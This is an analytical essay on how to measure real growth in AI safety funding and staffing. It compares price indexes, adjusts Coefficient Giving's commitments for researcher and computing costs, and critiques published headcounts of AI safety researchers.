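The US Employment Cost Index tracks what employers pay for labour, including benefits. It holds the mix of occupations and industries fixed, so it doesn't rise merely because the economy employs more engineers and fewer cashiers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026) puts the increase for civilian workers at 3.4% over the 12 months to December 2025. The increase was also 3.4% over the 12 months to June 2026.

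AI researchers are too few to move this index, so their salaries could rise steeply without showing up in it. Compounding the quarterly changes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for the year to June 2026 gives an increase of 2.9% in professional, scientific and technical services, 3.2% in the information industry and 3.7% in private colleges and universities. Safety researchers work in all three, along with a great many people whose pay is unrelated to AI.

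The same release shows how much the end date can matter. Private-sector wages rose 3.1% over the year to June but fell 0.4% after inflation, so consumer prices must have risen about 3.5%. Over the year to May, they rose 4.2%.

The Biomedical Research and Development Price Index is the best model for an AI safety index, because it follows the costs of one kind of research. The Bureau of Economic Analysis updates it every year for NIH, and its annual change indicates how much NIH's budget has to change to keep its purchasing power. An AI safety version would need yearly data on safety researchers' pay for comparable jobs, the prices they pay for computing, and the share of spending on each. No agency collects these data, so anyone who wants such an index has to build a rough one.

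| Index | Recent increase | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 2.7% in the year to December 2025; 4.2% in the year to May 2026 | What did donors give up? |
| Gross domestic purchases prices | 2.6% in 2025; annual rate of 5.8% in the second quarter of 2026 | What happened to US prices in general? |
| GDP deflator | Annual rate of 6.4% in the second quarter of 2026 | How does safety compare with official research statistics? |
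| Employment costs | 3.4% in the year to December 2025; 3.4% in the year to June 2026 | What happened to pay in general? |
| AI safety research costs | No index exists | How much research does the money buy? |

### The doubling of 2025 in real terms

Published rates for 2025 can replace the illustrative 3%. It makes almost no difference.

| Deflator | Price increase | Real growth factor |
|---|---|---|
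| None | 0% | 2.09 |
| Gross domestic purchases prices | 2.6% | 2.04 |
| Consumer prices | 2.7% | 2.03 |
| Illustrative general inflation | 3.0% | 2.03 |
| Employment costs | 3.4% | 2.02 |
| Illustrative researcher cost | 20.0% | 1.74 |

The gross domestic purchases figure fits the dates best because, like the commitments, it compares all of 2025 with all of 2024. The consumer price and employment cost figures compare one December with the next. Funding is growing so fast that this difference affects only the second decimal place.

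A more serious objection is that commitments pay for work in later years, at later prices. But this applies to both the 2024 and 2025 commitments, so the effect largely cancels out unless inflation changes. Suppose recipients spend half of each year's commitments in the same year and half in the next, and consumer prices rise 2.7% in 2025 and 4.2% in 2026. The real growth factor then falls from 2.03 to 2.02.

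Coefficient's growth in 2025 was 109% before adjusting for inflation. The cost of safety research would have had to rise by more than that to turn this growth into a decline, and no plausible rate of general inflation is that high. Real growth was below 109%, but how far below is much harder to establish because it depends on changes in salaries and computing costs.

### Measuring money in researchers

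Economists who study innovation have a standard way of dealing with rising salaries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked whether it now takes more research to achieve the same rate of progress. They had figures for research spending, but wages had risen over the decades they were studying. They therefore divided the spending by the wage of skilled workers:

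effective researchers = research spending / skilled wage

The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, whether or not it all went on salaries.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace held from 1971 to 2014, while the number of effective researchers working on chips rose 18-fold, so each contributed about an eighteenth as much to the rate of progress in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

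Without the wage adjustment, the comparison would have been misleading. Research spending rises over time partly because wages rise generally, so progress per dollar can fall even when progress per researcher hasn't changed.

If a researcher cost $300,000 in 2024 and $360,000 in 2025, Coefficient's AI safety commitments would have paid for 560 years of researcher time with the 2024 money and 975 with the 2025 money, an increase by a factor of 1.74. The factor would be the same for any starting cost that rose by 20%. At $600,000 rising to $720,000, for example, the commitments would have paid for half as many years of researcher time in both cases.

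Bloom and colleagues, however, divided spending on chips, crops and medicine by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, not by the pay of specialists such as chip engineers. If chip engineers' pay rises faster than other graduates' pay, this method counts the difference as more research effort rather than a higher price. The nearest published equivalent for AI safety in 2025 is the 3.4% rise in employment costs, which gives a factor of 2.02. Getting 1.74 requires using a wage specific to AI researchers and assuming that its rise bought no extra research effort.

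The method also works less well for equipment here than in its original setting. To justify dividing all research spending by a wage, Bloom and colleagues use a model in which the economy makes a single good that people can consume, invest or use for research. Equipment can't become cheaper relative to other goods in that model. But computing prices have changed a great deal relative to other prices, so the number of effective researchers is more informative for a group that mostly pays salaries than for one that rents thousands of chips.

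In the original study, the choice of deflator mattered less than the choice of what to count. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of graduates' income as the deflator, but the industry-wide increase ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold depending on which companies' research they counted towards Moore's law, and how heavily. The same is likely to be true of AI safety, where a change of scope can alter a total far more than a few points of inflation.

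More research effort doesn't guarantee proportionately more findings, because people may duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues check for this by raising research effort to the power of 0.75. On that assumption, 1.74 times the effort yields about 1.5 times the results. A deflator shouldn't include this reduction, because real funding growth measures research inputs, not results.

### Higher pay as a price and as a purchase

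When a safety researcher gets a 20% raise to turn down an offer from an AI company, the funder pays more for the same work. If most of the increase in safety salaries comes from raises like this, dividing by researchers' pay is correct and 1.74 is the better estimate.

Alternatively, higher salaries may attract better people. An organisation that used to hire recent graduates at $200,000 might offer $240,000 and hire someone who has run large experiments at an AI company. If the new researcher gets 20% more done, the price of research hasn't changed. Dividing by average pay would then remove a real improvement from the measure, and the general deflators, with their factor of about 2.03, would be more accurate.

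Economists often assume that pay reflects ability, which favours the second view. Bloom and colleagues rely on this assumption when they use wages to determine how much each researcher counts. If a growing field has to hire less talented people, those people earn less and so add less to measured effort. The argument is weaker for AI safety because AI companies set much of the market rate, and they pay for people who can improve products. If the commercial value of a skill doubles while its usefulness for safety research stays the same, a safety organisation has to pay more for the same work. A skill's commercial value and its value for safety research overlap, since running large experiments is useful in both jobs, but there is no reason for them to rise together.

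Growth in funding may itself raise the cost of researchers. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries "to compete for top talent". It also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. When one funder supplies most of the money and experienced researchers are scarce, some of each funding increase will be spent bidding for people who already work in the field. The cost of a researcher is then likely to rise fastest in the years when nominal funding does, so adjusting for general inflation will be least accurate in those years.

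Both views are probably partly right. If half of a 20% rise in researchers' salaries is a price increase and half reflects higher quality, the deflator for researchers is about 10% and Coefficient's growth factor is 1.90.

### Evidence on researchers' pay

Average pay is a misleading guide to the price of researchers, because it changes with the mix of staff. The non-profit behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose engineering jobs pay $250,000 to $350,000, was also advertising for a product manager at $100,000 to $150,000, according to Manifund. A team with one engineer and one product manager, each paid the midpoint of their range, has an average salary of $212,500. If it hires two more engineers at the same salary as the first, the average rises 21%, to about $256,000, even though nobody's pay has changed.

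Average salaries can also understate how much pay has risen for a given level of ability. Bloom and colleagues worry about this with graduates' average income, because the average graduate may become less able as more people go to university. In AI safety, an influx of junior researchers from training programmes could similarly hold the average salary steady even if every experienced researcher's pay rose.

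The Employment Cost Index avoids both problems by holding the mix of jobs fixed, and a small version for AI safety is feasible. It would compare advertisements for the same role at the same organisation in two different years, using the midpoint of each salary range and excluding roles whose duties or seniority had changed. Archived job boards would supply the older advertisements. Form 990 also lists an organisation's best-paid employees by name, so researchers can track one person's pay from year to year. However, the returns arrive too late to establish how pay changed in 2025, and they over-represent managers.

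Until someone does this, the available evidence is limited to rough estimates made several years apart. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumed $300,000 per company researcher in 2016, and the 2023 overview used $400,000 for Google DeepMind and $600,000 for OpenAI and Anthropic. Over seven years, those figures imply that costs per researcher grew about 4% a year at DeepMind and 10% at OpenAI. Neither source measured these costs directly, and they estimated overheads differently, so the growth rates could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

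Applying the two rates to 2025 gives Coefficient's commitments a real growth factor of 2.01 or 1.89, both well above the 1.74 implied by a 20% rise in salaries. A 20% rise is still possible, because competition for AI researchers may have intensified since 2023 and pay at companies may differ from pay at the non-profits that Coefficient funds. But a claim that higher salaries account for a third of the growth in funding needs evidence about pay for the same jobs in 2024 and 2025, and nobody has published it.

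### Computing prices can move either way

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, has fallen steeply, while running the newest models on benchmarks has become more expensive. Both trends can hold because matching one year's best model is far cheaper a year later, but by then the best model is larger or does more computation for each answer.

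In a hypothetical example, a team has $100,000 a year for computing, and an experiment on the best available model costs $1,000, so the team can run 100 experiments. A year later, the same experiment costs $250 on a model as capable as the first, so the budget pays for 400 experiments. On the new best model, an experiment costs $1,500, so the budget pays for about 67. The team's cost per experiment has fallen by 75% if last year's level of capability is enough, but has risen by 50% if the team needs the best model.

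Much interpretability research can use older or smaller models, so the falling price is the right deflator for that work. A team that tests each new release for dangerous abilities has to use that release, so the rising price applies. Many projects develop an experiment on cheap models and use the newest one for the final run. Their deflator is an average of the two prices, weighted by how much the team spent on each kind of model.

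The newest models cost more partly because they use more computation, which a price index would normally treat as a larger quantity, not a higher price. By that standard, the right measure is the hourly price of a given chip. But a funder who wants every new model tested cares about the cost per test. If that cost rises by half, a fixed budget covers a third fewer models, regardless of the hourly price.

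A better model may also make researchers more productive by writing code or analysing results that they would otherwise have to handle themselves. Like duplication between researchers, this affects research output, so it doesn't belong in the deflator.

### Combining the prices

A weighted index multiplies each price change by that item's share of spending in the first year and adds up the results:

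cost growth = (labour share × labour price growth) + (compute share × compute price growth) + (other share × other price growth)

Labour's share of spending differs greatly between organisations. Based on the ratios of total expenses to wages in the 2023 overview, wages made up about 62% of spending at the more theoretical Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 30% at the more experimental Redwood Research. These percentages slightly understate labour's share because they leave out payroll taxes and benefits.

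The table uses these wage shares for two imaginary organisations. The split of the remaining money between computing and other costs is assumed, as are the price changes of 20% for pay, 3% for other costs, and either a halving or a 50% rise for computing. The last two rows show Coefficient's nominal growth factor of 2.09 adjusted by each index.

| | Mostly theory | Mostly experiments |
|---|---|---|
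| Labour share | 62.5% | 30% |
| Compute share | 5% | 50% |
| Other share | 32.5% | 20% |
| Cost growth if computing halves in price | 11% | −18% |
| Cost growth if computing rises by half | 16% | 32% |
| Real growth factor if computing halves in price | 1.88 | 2.56 |
| Real growth factor if computing rises by half | 1.80 | 1.59 |

Salaries largely determine the theory group's real growth, since computing hardly affects its costs. If the price of computing halves, the experimental group's total costs can fall even when salaries rise 20%. In that case, its real funding grows faster than its nominal funding.

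Replacing the assumed rates for pay and other costs with the published 2025 rates (3.4% for employment and 2.6% for general purchases) doesn't narrow the range for the experimental group. Its real growth factor is 2.73 if the price of computing halves and 1.65 if it rises by half. The theory group's factor is 2.08 in the first case and 1.98 in the second. Better salary data would improve the estimate for organisations like the theory group, but data on computing prices would help more for the field's experimental work.

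Fixed shares cause trouble when prices move this much. Imagine a group that splits its money equally between labour and computing. Pay rises 20%, computing halves in price, and the group responds by running so many more experiments that computing takes 70% of its budget by the second year. With the first year's shares, costs fell by 15%. With the second year's shares, they fell by 39%:

1 / (0.7 / 0.5 + 0.3 / 1.2) = 0.61

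Statisticians usually combine the two indexes by taking their geometric mean, here the square root of 0.85 × 0.61, which gives a fall of about 28%. The problem is a real one, since Coefficient also encourages its grantees to budget more for computing. An index that kept the 2024 shares for several years would soon stop reflecting how organisations spend their money.

### When ordinary inflation matters

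Adjusting for general inflation makes very little difference when measuring one year of rapid growth, but over ten years it can determine whether an organisation grew at all in real terms.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a budget of $1.75 million in 2016, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. An imaginary organisation that started with the same budget and had $2.5 million ten years later would have grown by 43% in nominal terms. The table shows how its purchasing power would have changed at three illustrative rates of cost growth.

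| Yearly cost growth | Budget needed to stand still | Real change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $2.35 million | 6% |
| 5% | $2.85 million | −12% |
| 10% | $4.54 million | −45% |

At 3% a year, inflation alone accounts for most of the increase. That rate is close to the long-run American average. The Consumer Price Index rose from an average of 100 in 1982–84 to 337.5 in October 2026, or about 2.8% a year. Inflation in the decade to 2026 was above that average because the decade included the high inflation of 2021 to 2023.

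The field as a whole has grown too fast for inflation to reverse the trend. If its spending had risen fifty-fold over ten years, 3% annual inflation would reduce the real increase to 37-fold, and the annual growth rate from 48% to 44%. Inflation matters more for older and steadier organisations and for government programmes with fixed budgets.

Inflation can erode the value of a funding surge, as it did in American medical research. NIH's funding doubled between 1998 and 2003, to $27.2 billion, and by 2026 it had risen another 75%, to $47.5 billion. But the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026), which uses the biomedical price index, estimates that the 2026 budget buys 10.3% less than the 2003 budget did. These figures imply that the cost of biomedical research rose about 95% over the 23 years, or 2.9% a year. That is an ordinary rate of inflation,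 but NIH's funding grew only about 2.5% a year.

NIH's purchasing power fell fairly steadily for more than a decade after 2003 and recovered only when Congress gave it increases above research inflation every year from 2016 to 2023. AI safety funding could lose purchasing power in the same way if its largest funders stop increasing their commitments. Commitments held at $1 billion a year would lose about 14% of their purchasing power over five years if costs rose 3% a year, and 38% if they rose 10%.

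The UK AI Security Institute's budget has increased by 20%, to an average of £60 million a year, which has to last until 2029-30. A proper adjustment would use a British price index, but 3% annual inflation serves as an illustration. At that rate, if the institute spends the same amount each year, its real increase since 2025-26 will have shrunk to about 7% by 2029-30. If costs grow by 5% a year instead, it will be able to buy slightly less in 2029-30 than it could before the increase.

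## Counting the people who work on AI safety

Measuring growth by headcount doesn't require a price index. If 300 people did safety research in one year and 600 did it three years later, the field's labour doubled, whatever happened to salaries. But no agency keeps a register of safety researchers, so all published figures are estimates.

The best-known estimates come from two forum posts by Stephen McAleese. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gives about 300 full-time equivalents (FTE) in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as governance and policy. The follow-up, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), gives about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTE.

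### How McAleese made the counts

Both counts list organisations and estimate the number of full-time equivalent staff (FTE) at each. In 2022 McAleese relied most on web pages that name an organisation's researchers, followed by asking people who worked there, the names on its publications, and LinkedIn. In 2025 he found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then checked each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and research output. He told a commenter that the final number for each organisation was "an intuitive guess based on this information".

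The 2022 post's estimates are rough. It puts OpenAI's technical safety staff at 20, with a 95% range of 5 to 50. For the whole technical field it gives 277, with a range of 99 to 558. That range is too wide because the post added up all the low figures to get the lower end and all the high figures to get the upper end. The 2025 post gives no ranges.

The posts count people at recognised safety organisations. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley made this point in a comment on the 2025 post, and McAleese agreed. A university researcher who spends half the week on alignment and half on ordinary language-model work counts as zero, because the university isn't on the list.

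The method of counting people outside organisations also changed. The 2022 technical count has an "Other" row with 80 people: independent researchers, students, and participants in training programmes. The 2025 list has no such row, though it includes a few individuals as one-person organisations.

### One dataset, several growth rates

The two posts support very different yearly growth rates.

| Calculation | Technical | Non-technical | Both |
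|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded totals, 2022 to 2025 | 26% | 71% | 40% |
| Totals before rounding | 30% | 80% | 45% |
| McAleese's fitted models, 2010 to 2025 | 21% | About 30% | Not given |

Rounding alone changes the combined rate by five percentage points. The 2022 tables add up to 363 people, and rounding that to 400 raises the starting figure by a tenth.

The fitted technical rate is lower than the other two partly because it covers a longer period. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to 15 years of estimates, and growth was slow for the first ten. The data for the last year, 2025, was also incomplete. A commenter thought the curve was starting to level off that year, and McAleese replied that it was only September, so the list couldn't include organisations that would open later.

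The 2022 post fitted a growth rate of 28% a year, and its model predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025. The 2025 count was 604. Most of the difference comes from the model's low starting point rather than faster growth. The list behind the model added up to only 237 people, 40 fewer than the 277 counted in the same post. Growth of 28% a year from 277 would have given 581.

The non-technical growth rate of about 30% has a different problem, because McAleese fitted a straight line to those figures. On a straight line, the field gains the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling and no single rate describes it. For example, a field that gains 40 people a year grows 40% when it goes from 100 to 140, but only 9% when it goes from 460 to 500.

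Comparing the first and last years of the series does reproduce the 30%. DeepMind, with 10 people, is the only non-technical entry that goes back to 2010, and the published table totals 489 for 2025. The post's text gives 500, based on four more organisations than the table shows. Growth from 10 to 489 over 15 years is 30% a year. If DeepMind had one person on AI governance in the year it opened, rather than ten, the rate would be 51%.

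### Guessing an organisation's past size

DeepMind has ten governance staff in 2010 because of the way McAleese fills in the past. He had present sizes and founding dates but no yearly staff figures, so he used back-projection. The 2025 post assumes that every organisation has always been the size it is now. The 2022 post assumes that each one grew in a straight line from zero:

past size = present size × years since founding at that date / years since founding now

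DeepMind's technical safety staff are an example of what each rule does. The 2025 list records 30 FTE for the company and a founding date of 2010. The last column has estimates made at the time. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* provides the one for 2016.

| Year | Constant size | Straight line from zero | Estimate at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30 | 0 | None |
| 2016 | 30 | 12 | 3 to 4 |
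| 2022 | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

From 2016 to 2025, the constant rule gives no growth, the straight-line rule gives 11% a year, and the estimates made at the time give about 27%. Both rules overcount people in the early years because DeepMind did little safety work at first, but the constant rule overcounts them by much more.

When a group hires quickly and then stops, the straight line instead underestimates its early headcount. Redwood Research opened in 2021 and has 10 FTE on the 2025 list, so a straight line gives it 2.5 in 2022, but McAleese counted 12 there at the time.

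For the field as a whole, the growth estimate depends more on the choice of rule than on anything else in the data. Applied to the 2025 technical list, the constant rule gives 386 people in 2022 and growth of 16% a year to reach 604 in 2025. McAleese suggested a variant in a reply, which assumes that each surviving group grew in a straight line from one person. It gives about 160 people in 2022 and growth of about 55% a year. The actual count in 2022 was 277, about midway between the two estimates.

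The model estimates that about 50 people were doing this research in 2015. A reader who remembered the field then thought there were at most 30, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high and that the constant rule is wrong for early years. This error biases the fitted growth rate of 21% downwards, because overestimating the starting number makes later growth look smaller.

### What changed between the two lists

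Comparing the 2022 and 2025 counts avoids back-projection, but the lists changed between those years. Matching the entries one by one shows where the extra people came from.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Count in 2022 | 277 | 86 |
| Change at groups on both lists | +56 | +90 |
| Groups that closed or left the list | −30 | 0 |
| "Other" rows, dropped in 2025 | −80 | −10 |
| Groups from 2022 or earlier, new to the list | +143 | +128 |
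| Groups founded since 2022 | +238 | +195 |
| Count in 2025 | 604 | 489 |

Almost a third of the non-technical increase comes from organisations that already existed in 2022 but weren't on the list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, so that share isn't new capacity.

The non-technical scope widened too. In 2022 McAleese counted researchers, while the 2025 list includes 79 FTE at organisations classed as advocacy, 20 of them at the protest group Pause AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is listed both as a closed technical group with 10 people and as a new non-technical group with 5, but it is an existing organisation that gave up most of its research for advocacy.

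As another sign of growth in governance research, McAleese cites the number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance", which rose from 45 to more than 300, or about 88% a year. Researchers choose their own tags, so some of the increase comes from new people and some from existing researchers adopting a newly fashionable label.

The 17 technical groups on both lists grew from 167 to 223 FTE, or 10% a year. Apart Research, which runs research events and fellowships, grew from 4 to 30 FTE and accounts for almost half of that increase. Without it, the rate is 6% a year. The 12 non-technical organisations on both lists grew from 76 to 166 FTE, or 30% a year.

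So established technical groups grew slowly, at least by these guesses, and most of the field's growth came from new groups. METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, together had 50 people in 2025, and the interpretability company Goodfire had 29. None of the three was on the 2022 list, so the matched sample leaves them out and its 10% figure understates the field's growth.

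The two lists give a range for the growth rate. Technical organisations had 197 people in 2022, excluding the "Other" row, which has no counterpart in 2025. If the older groups that McAleese added later were already at their present size in 2022, the true figure was 340, and growth to 604 was 21% a year. If those groups had nobody in 2022, growth was 45% a year. For technical and non-technical organisations together, the same calculation gives a range of 26% to 59% a year. The headline 40% falls inside that range, but the lists can't narrow the range much further.

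### Errors and objections

Readers of the 2025 post found several mistakes, including two rows for Apart Research, one with 10 FTE and the other with 40. McAleese confirmed that this was a mistake and replaced both rows with a single entry of 30, and the technical total fell from 620 to 604. The last line of the table still gives the old figure of 645 for active and closed groups combined, so anyone who copies it overstates the current field by 7%.

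The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that the center had about 18 technical FTE, compared with 10 on the list. The difference affects the matched sample because the 2022 count gave the center 25. The list's figure implies that the center has shrunk by 60% since then, while the researcher's implies a fall of about a quarter.

The same researcher pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names. The technical list has one group at Peking University, with 10 FTE. It also includes few academics elsewhere, and McAleese agreed that the method misses people who contribute to safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Including these people would raise the total. Whether it would also raise the growth rate depends on how many of them there were in 2022, which nobody has counted.

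The figures for AI companies surprised several readers. The 2025 technical list has 40 FTE at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. One commenter thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese explained that he counts teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, judging from what they publish. He added that he could be underestimating companies that had grown fast.

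Publications are a poor guide to the number of safety staff at companies, because companies don't publish everything those staff do. If the true company total were three times McAleese's figure of 90, the technical count would be 784, and growth since 2022 would be 41% a year instead of 30%. That assumes the 2022 company figures were right. If they were too low by the same factor, correcting both years would hardly change the growth rate.

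Some non-technical entries are probably too high. The list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25 FTE. A member of the centre wrote that it covers a wide range of ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of the work bears on the risks of very advanced AI. That would be about 6 FTE. McAleese offered to reduce the figure, but the published table still has 25. Using 6 lowers growth in the matched non-technical sample from 30% a year to 25%.

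A commenter made the same complaint about the 2022 count, going through the non-technical list of 93 people and concluding that the real number was about 55. McAleese removed or reduced some entries and added others, which brought the total to 86. These disagreements have a large effect on the estimated growth rate because the starting number is so small. Growth to 500 works out to 80% a year if the starting number is 86, and 109% a year if it is 55.

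The most serious objection is that the list misses people. The 2025 post shows more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2022 post showed fewer than 50 for the same year. One commenter inferred from this that McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, and suggested that the true current number might be 50% to 100% above his count. McAleese replied that the new list was longer and that he had changed the back-projection rule.

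The constant-size rule explains the whole revision to the 2016 estimate. The rule gives 110 researchers when applied to the 2022 data and 108 when applied to the 2025 data. The longer list didn't raise the estimate, so the revision isn't evidence of an undercount.

The commenter may still be right for another reason. The two lists together include 37 technical groups that were active in 2025 and already existed in 2022. The 2022 list included only 17 of them, and those 17 had 61% of the 37 groups' staff in 2025. If the 2025 list also covers 61% of technical staff, the true total is about 990, or 64% above McAleese's figure. That estimate is probably too high, because the 2025 search was more thorough and the "Other" row in 2022 counted some of the people whose groups were missing. But the 2022 list missed 20 of the 37 groups, so the 2025 list is probably incomplete too.

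### Other people's counts

More recently, Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, cites the total of 1,100 but says it may be an undercount because it includes only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that "a few thousand people" work on the most important risks from very advanced AI, but Qureshi doesn't explain how it reached that figure.

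Part of the gap comes from scope, because the article's list of risks includes engineered weapons, the seizure of power by small groups and the welfare of AI systems, some of which McAleese's organisations hardly work on. Another guide, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, puts the number of people working on alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". That is closer to McAleese's 604 technical FTE and consistent with an undercount of the size the commenter suspected, but it can't confirm the undercount because it is a round number given without a method.

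Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was less cautious, writing in an undated reply to a reader that he was "pretty confident" that people working on misalignment number in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. He added that the organisation had commissioned newer estimates from an expert forecaster but had not yet published them. They would be useful because current informed guesses for roughly the same group range from 600 to several thousand.

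The careers adviser also estimated at the end of 2022 that there were about 400 people, the same as McAleese's rounded total. The two totals are not independent, though, because the adviser averaged three estimates, one of them adapted from McAleese's. For technical staff alone, the three estimates were 196, 267 and 580.

The figures of 400 people in 2022 and "a few thousand" in 2026 can't be compared directly. The 2022 figure left out about 800 people in supporting roles, a very uncertain estimate, and it is unclear from the 2026 article whether its figure includes them. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the field grew 7.5-fold from a base of 400, or 2.5-fold from a base of 1,200 that includes supporting roles.

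### Staff at government institutes

Staff counts are hard to compare even for government institutes, which should be the easiest part of the field to count. McAleese lists 50 technical and 25 non-technical full-time equivalent staff at the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, while its parent department reported over 100 technical staff in 2026. The institute may have doubled its technical staff in a year, or McAleese may have counted only half of them. Anyone who combines the two sources will record 100% growth without knowing whether the institute grew that much.

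The EU AI Office has 50 FTE on the 2025 list, more than any other non-technical entry, and the US center now called CAISI has 10. Because the AI Office also does compliance work, a count with a narrow scope should include only the staff of its units that evaluate dangerous capabilities. Researchers should look for staffing figures in annual reports and answers to parliamentary questions, and use the same kind of figure (staff in post or budgeted posts, with or without contractors) at every date.

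These three bodies represent real growth, whatever their exact size, because none of them existed in 2022. They add 135 people to McAleese's 2025 count.

### How to do a better count

The most useful improvement would be to count organisations' past staff from archived team pages instead of guessing. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of web pages, so a researcher can see who each organisation listed in, say, September 2022 and September 2025. If no copy exists from the right month, the nearest ones before and after are usually good enough.

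The names on a team page need to be converted to full-time equivalents (FTE). For example, a page with 12 names might list two advisers, three operations staff and seven researchers, one of them half-time. That group has 6.5 research FTE, or 9.5 with operations staff included. Either figure works if the same rule is used at both dates. Large companies rarely have such pages, and the best substitute is the number of company authors on safety papers in the 12 months before each date. This count leaves out staff who don't publish, but it does so at both dates.

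For broad institutes and university groups, a count also needs to estimate the share of staff time spent on in-scope work, and that estimate should change between dates only if the work has changed. The Leverhulme Centre rose from 4 FTE in the first count to 25 in the second, which could reflect a change in the centre or just a change in how strictly McAleese read its website.

The researcher then lists every organisation in one table with its headcount on each date, including zeros. If a search in 2025 finds a group that opened in 2019, the researcher also looks up its size in 2022 and corrects the 2022 total. Growth can then be broken down into hiring at continuing groups, new groups and closures, without counting older groups as growth because they were found late. People with two affiliations need to be split between them or assigned to one. Someone who moves from a closed group to a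 new one counts as an exit and an entry, which leaves the total unchanged.

That still leaves people who appear on no team page the researcher thought to check. Two lists of individuals, compiled separately, can give an idea of how many there are. If the lists are independent, the share of list B that also appears on list A is an estimate of how much of the whole field list A covers:

estimated total = people on list A × people on list B / people on both

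Suppose list A has 800 names, list B has 500 and 320 names are on both. List A contains 64% of list B, so it probably contains about 64% of the field, and the estimated total is 1,250.

AI Watch, a website by Issa Rice that tracks people and organisations in AI safety, could serve as a second list, but it would need work first. In 2022 a commenter on McAleese's post found that it was missing several well-known researchers and at least four organisations.

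Such lists are seldom independent. Both compilers will find the people at famous organisations and miss the same obscure people, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the field consists of 1,000 people at safety organisations and 1,000 academics, and each list includes 80% of the people at organisations but only 10% of the academics. Each list then has 900 names, with 650 on both, and the formula (900 × 900 / 650) gives about 1,250 people instead of 2,000.

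Calculating separately for each group solves the problem in this example. Each list has 800 people from organisations, with 640 on both, which gives an estimate of 1,000. Each also has 100 academics, with 10 on both, which again gives 1,000. The estimate for academics is fragile because it depends on only 10 shared names, and five more would cut it to 667. If both lists came from English-language websites, no calculation would recover the Chinese researchers who had no chance of appearing on either.

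Another approach is to search for jobs instead of organisations. The Georgetown centre CSET has done this for AI developers in the United States. It trained a classifier to recognise AI development roles, ran it over job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, and estimated the size of the workforce from a dataset of employee profiles. A version for AI safety could find people at companies and universities that aren't on any list of safety organisations. Profiles also include start and end dates, which would give past staff numbers without back-projection.

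Safety researchers are hard to count with a classifier because they are rare. If 1,000 of them sit among 500,000 other AI workers, a classifier that wrongly flags just 0.5% of the others will produce 2,500 false matches, more than twice the number of real ones. Somebody would have to read the few thousand flagged profiles by hand, which would take a few weeks. This would also settle what share of their time each person spends on safety, since many profiles describe what the person does.

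## Measuring whether organisations can use the money

Staff counts are most useful alongside funding totals, because dividing one by the other gives the money behind each person. Over any period:

funding growth = staff growth × growth in funding per FTE

Each term is a factor, so a tripling is written as 3 rather than 200%. Suppose an organisation's yearly income rises from $10 million to $30 million while its staff grows from 40 to 60 FTE. Funding grew by a factor of 3 and staff by a factor of 1.5, so funding per FTE doubled from $250,000 to $500,000. The increase per FTE could reflect higher pay, more computing, bigger reserves or waste. Here is one hypothetical breakdown.

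| Use of the money, per FTE | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $180,000 | $230,000 |
| Computing | $30,000 | $110,000 |
| Other costs | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Added to reserves | $0 | $100,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $500,000 |

Spending per FTE rose by only 60%, to $400,000, because the organisation kept the rest in reserve. A US non-profit's Form 990 lists total pay, total expenses and year-end net assets, so a researcher can separate salaries and reserves from everything else. Computing is usually reported within a broader expense category, so a researcher has to ask for that figure.

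Organisations don't record waste as a separate item in their accounts. The nearest evidence comes from comparing plans with results: how many budgeted posts were filled, how much of the chip time bought was used, and how many promised projects were finished. These comparisons need care, since a well-run experiment that finds nothing isn't waste.

Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments rose by a factor of 2.09 in 2025, while McAleese's totals imply that the field's staff grew about 40% a year. Dividing 2.09 by 1.40 gives a 49% rise in commitments per FTE. Spending per FTE probably rose less, because spending lags behind commitments.

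Redwood Research is a better test case. McAleese counted 10 FTE there in 2025, and Coefficient's two-year grant comes to at least $35 million a year, or $3.5 million per FTE. Redwood would need 70 people to spend that much at $500,000 per FTE, or 35 at $1 million, which allows for heavy computing. If its team page lists only 15 people in late 2027, most of the money will have gone to computing or will still be unspent.

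### New groups, closures and size

The lists in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* give founding years, so they also show how quickly new groups appear.

| Year founded | Technical groups | Non-technical groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 |

Besides the missing months, a new group takes time to become visible, so the fall in 2025 is weak evidence of a slowdown.

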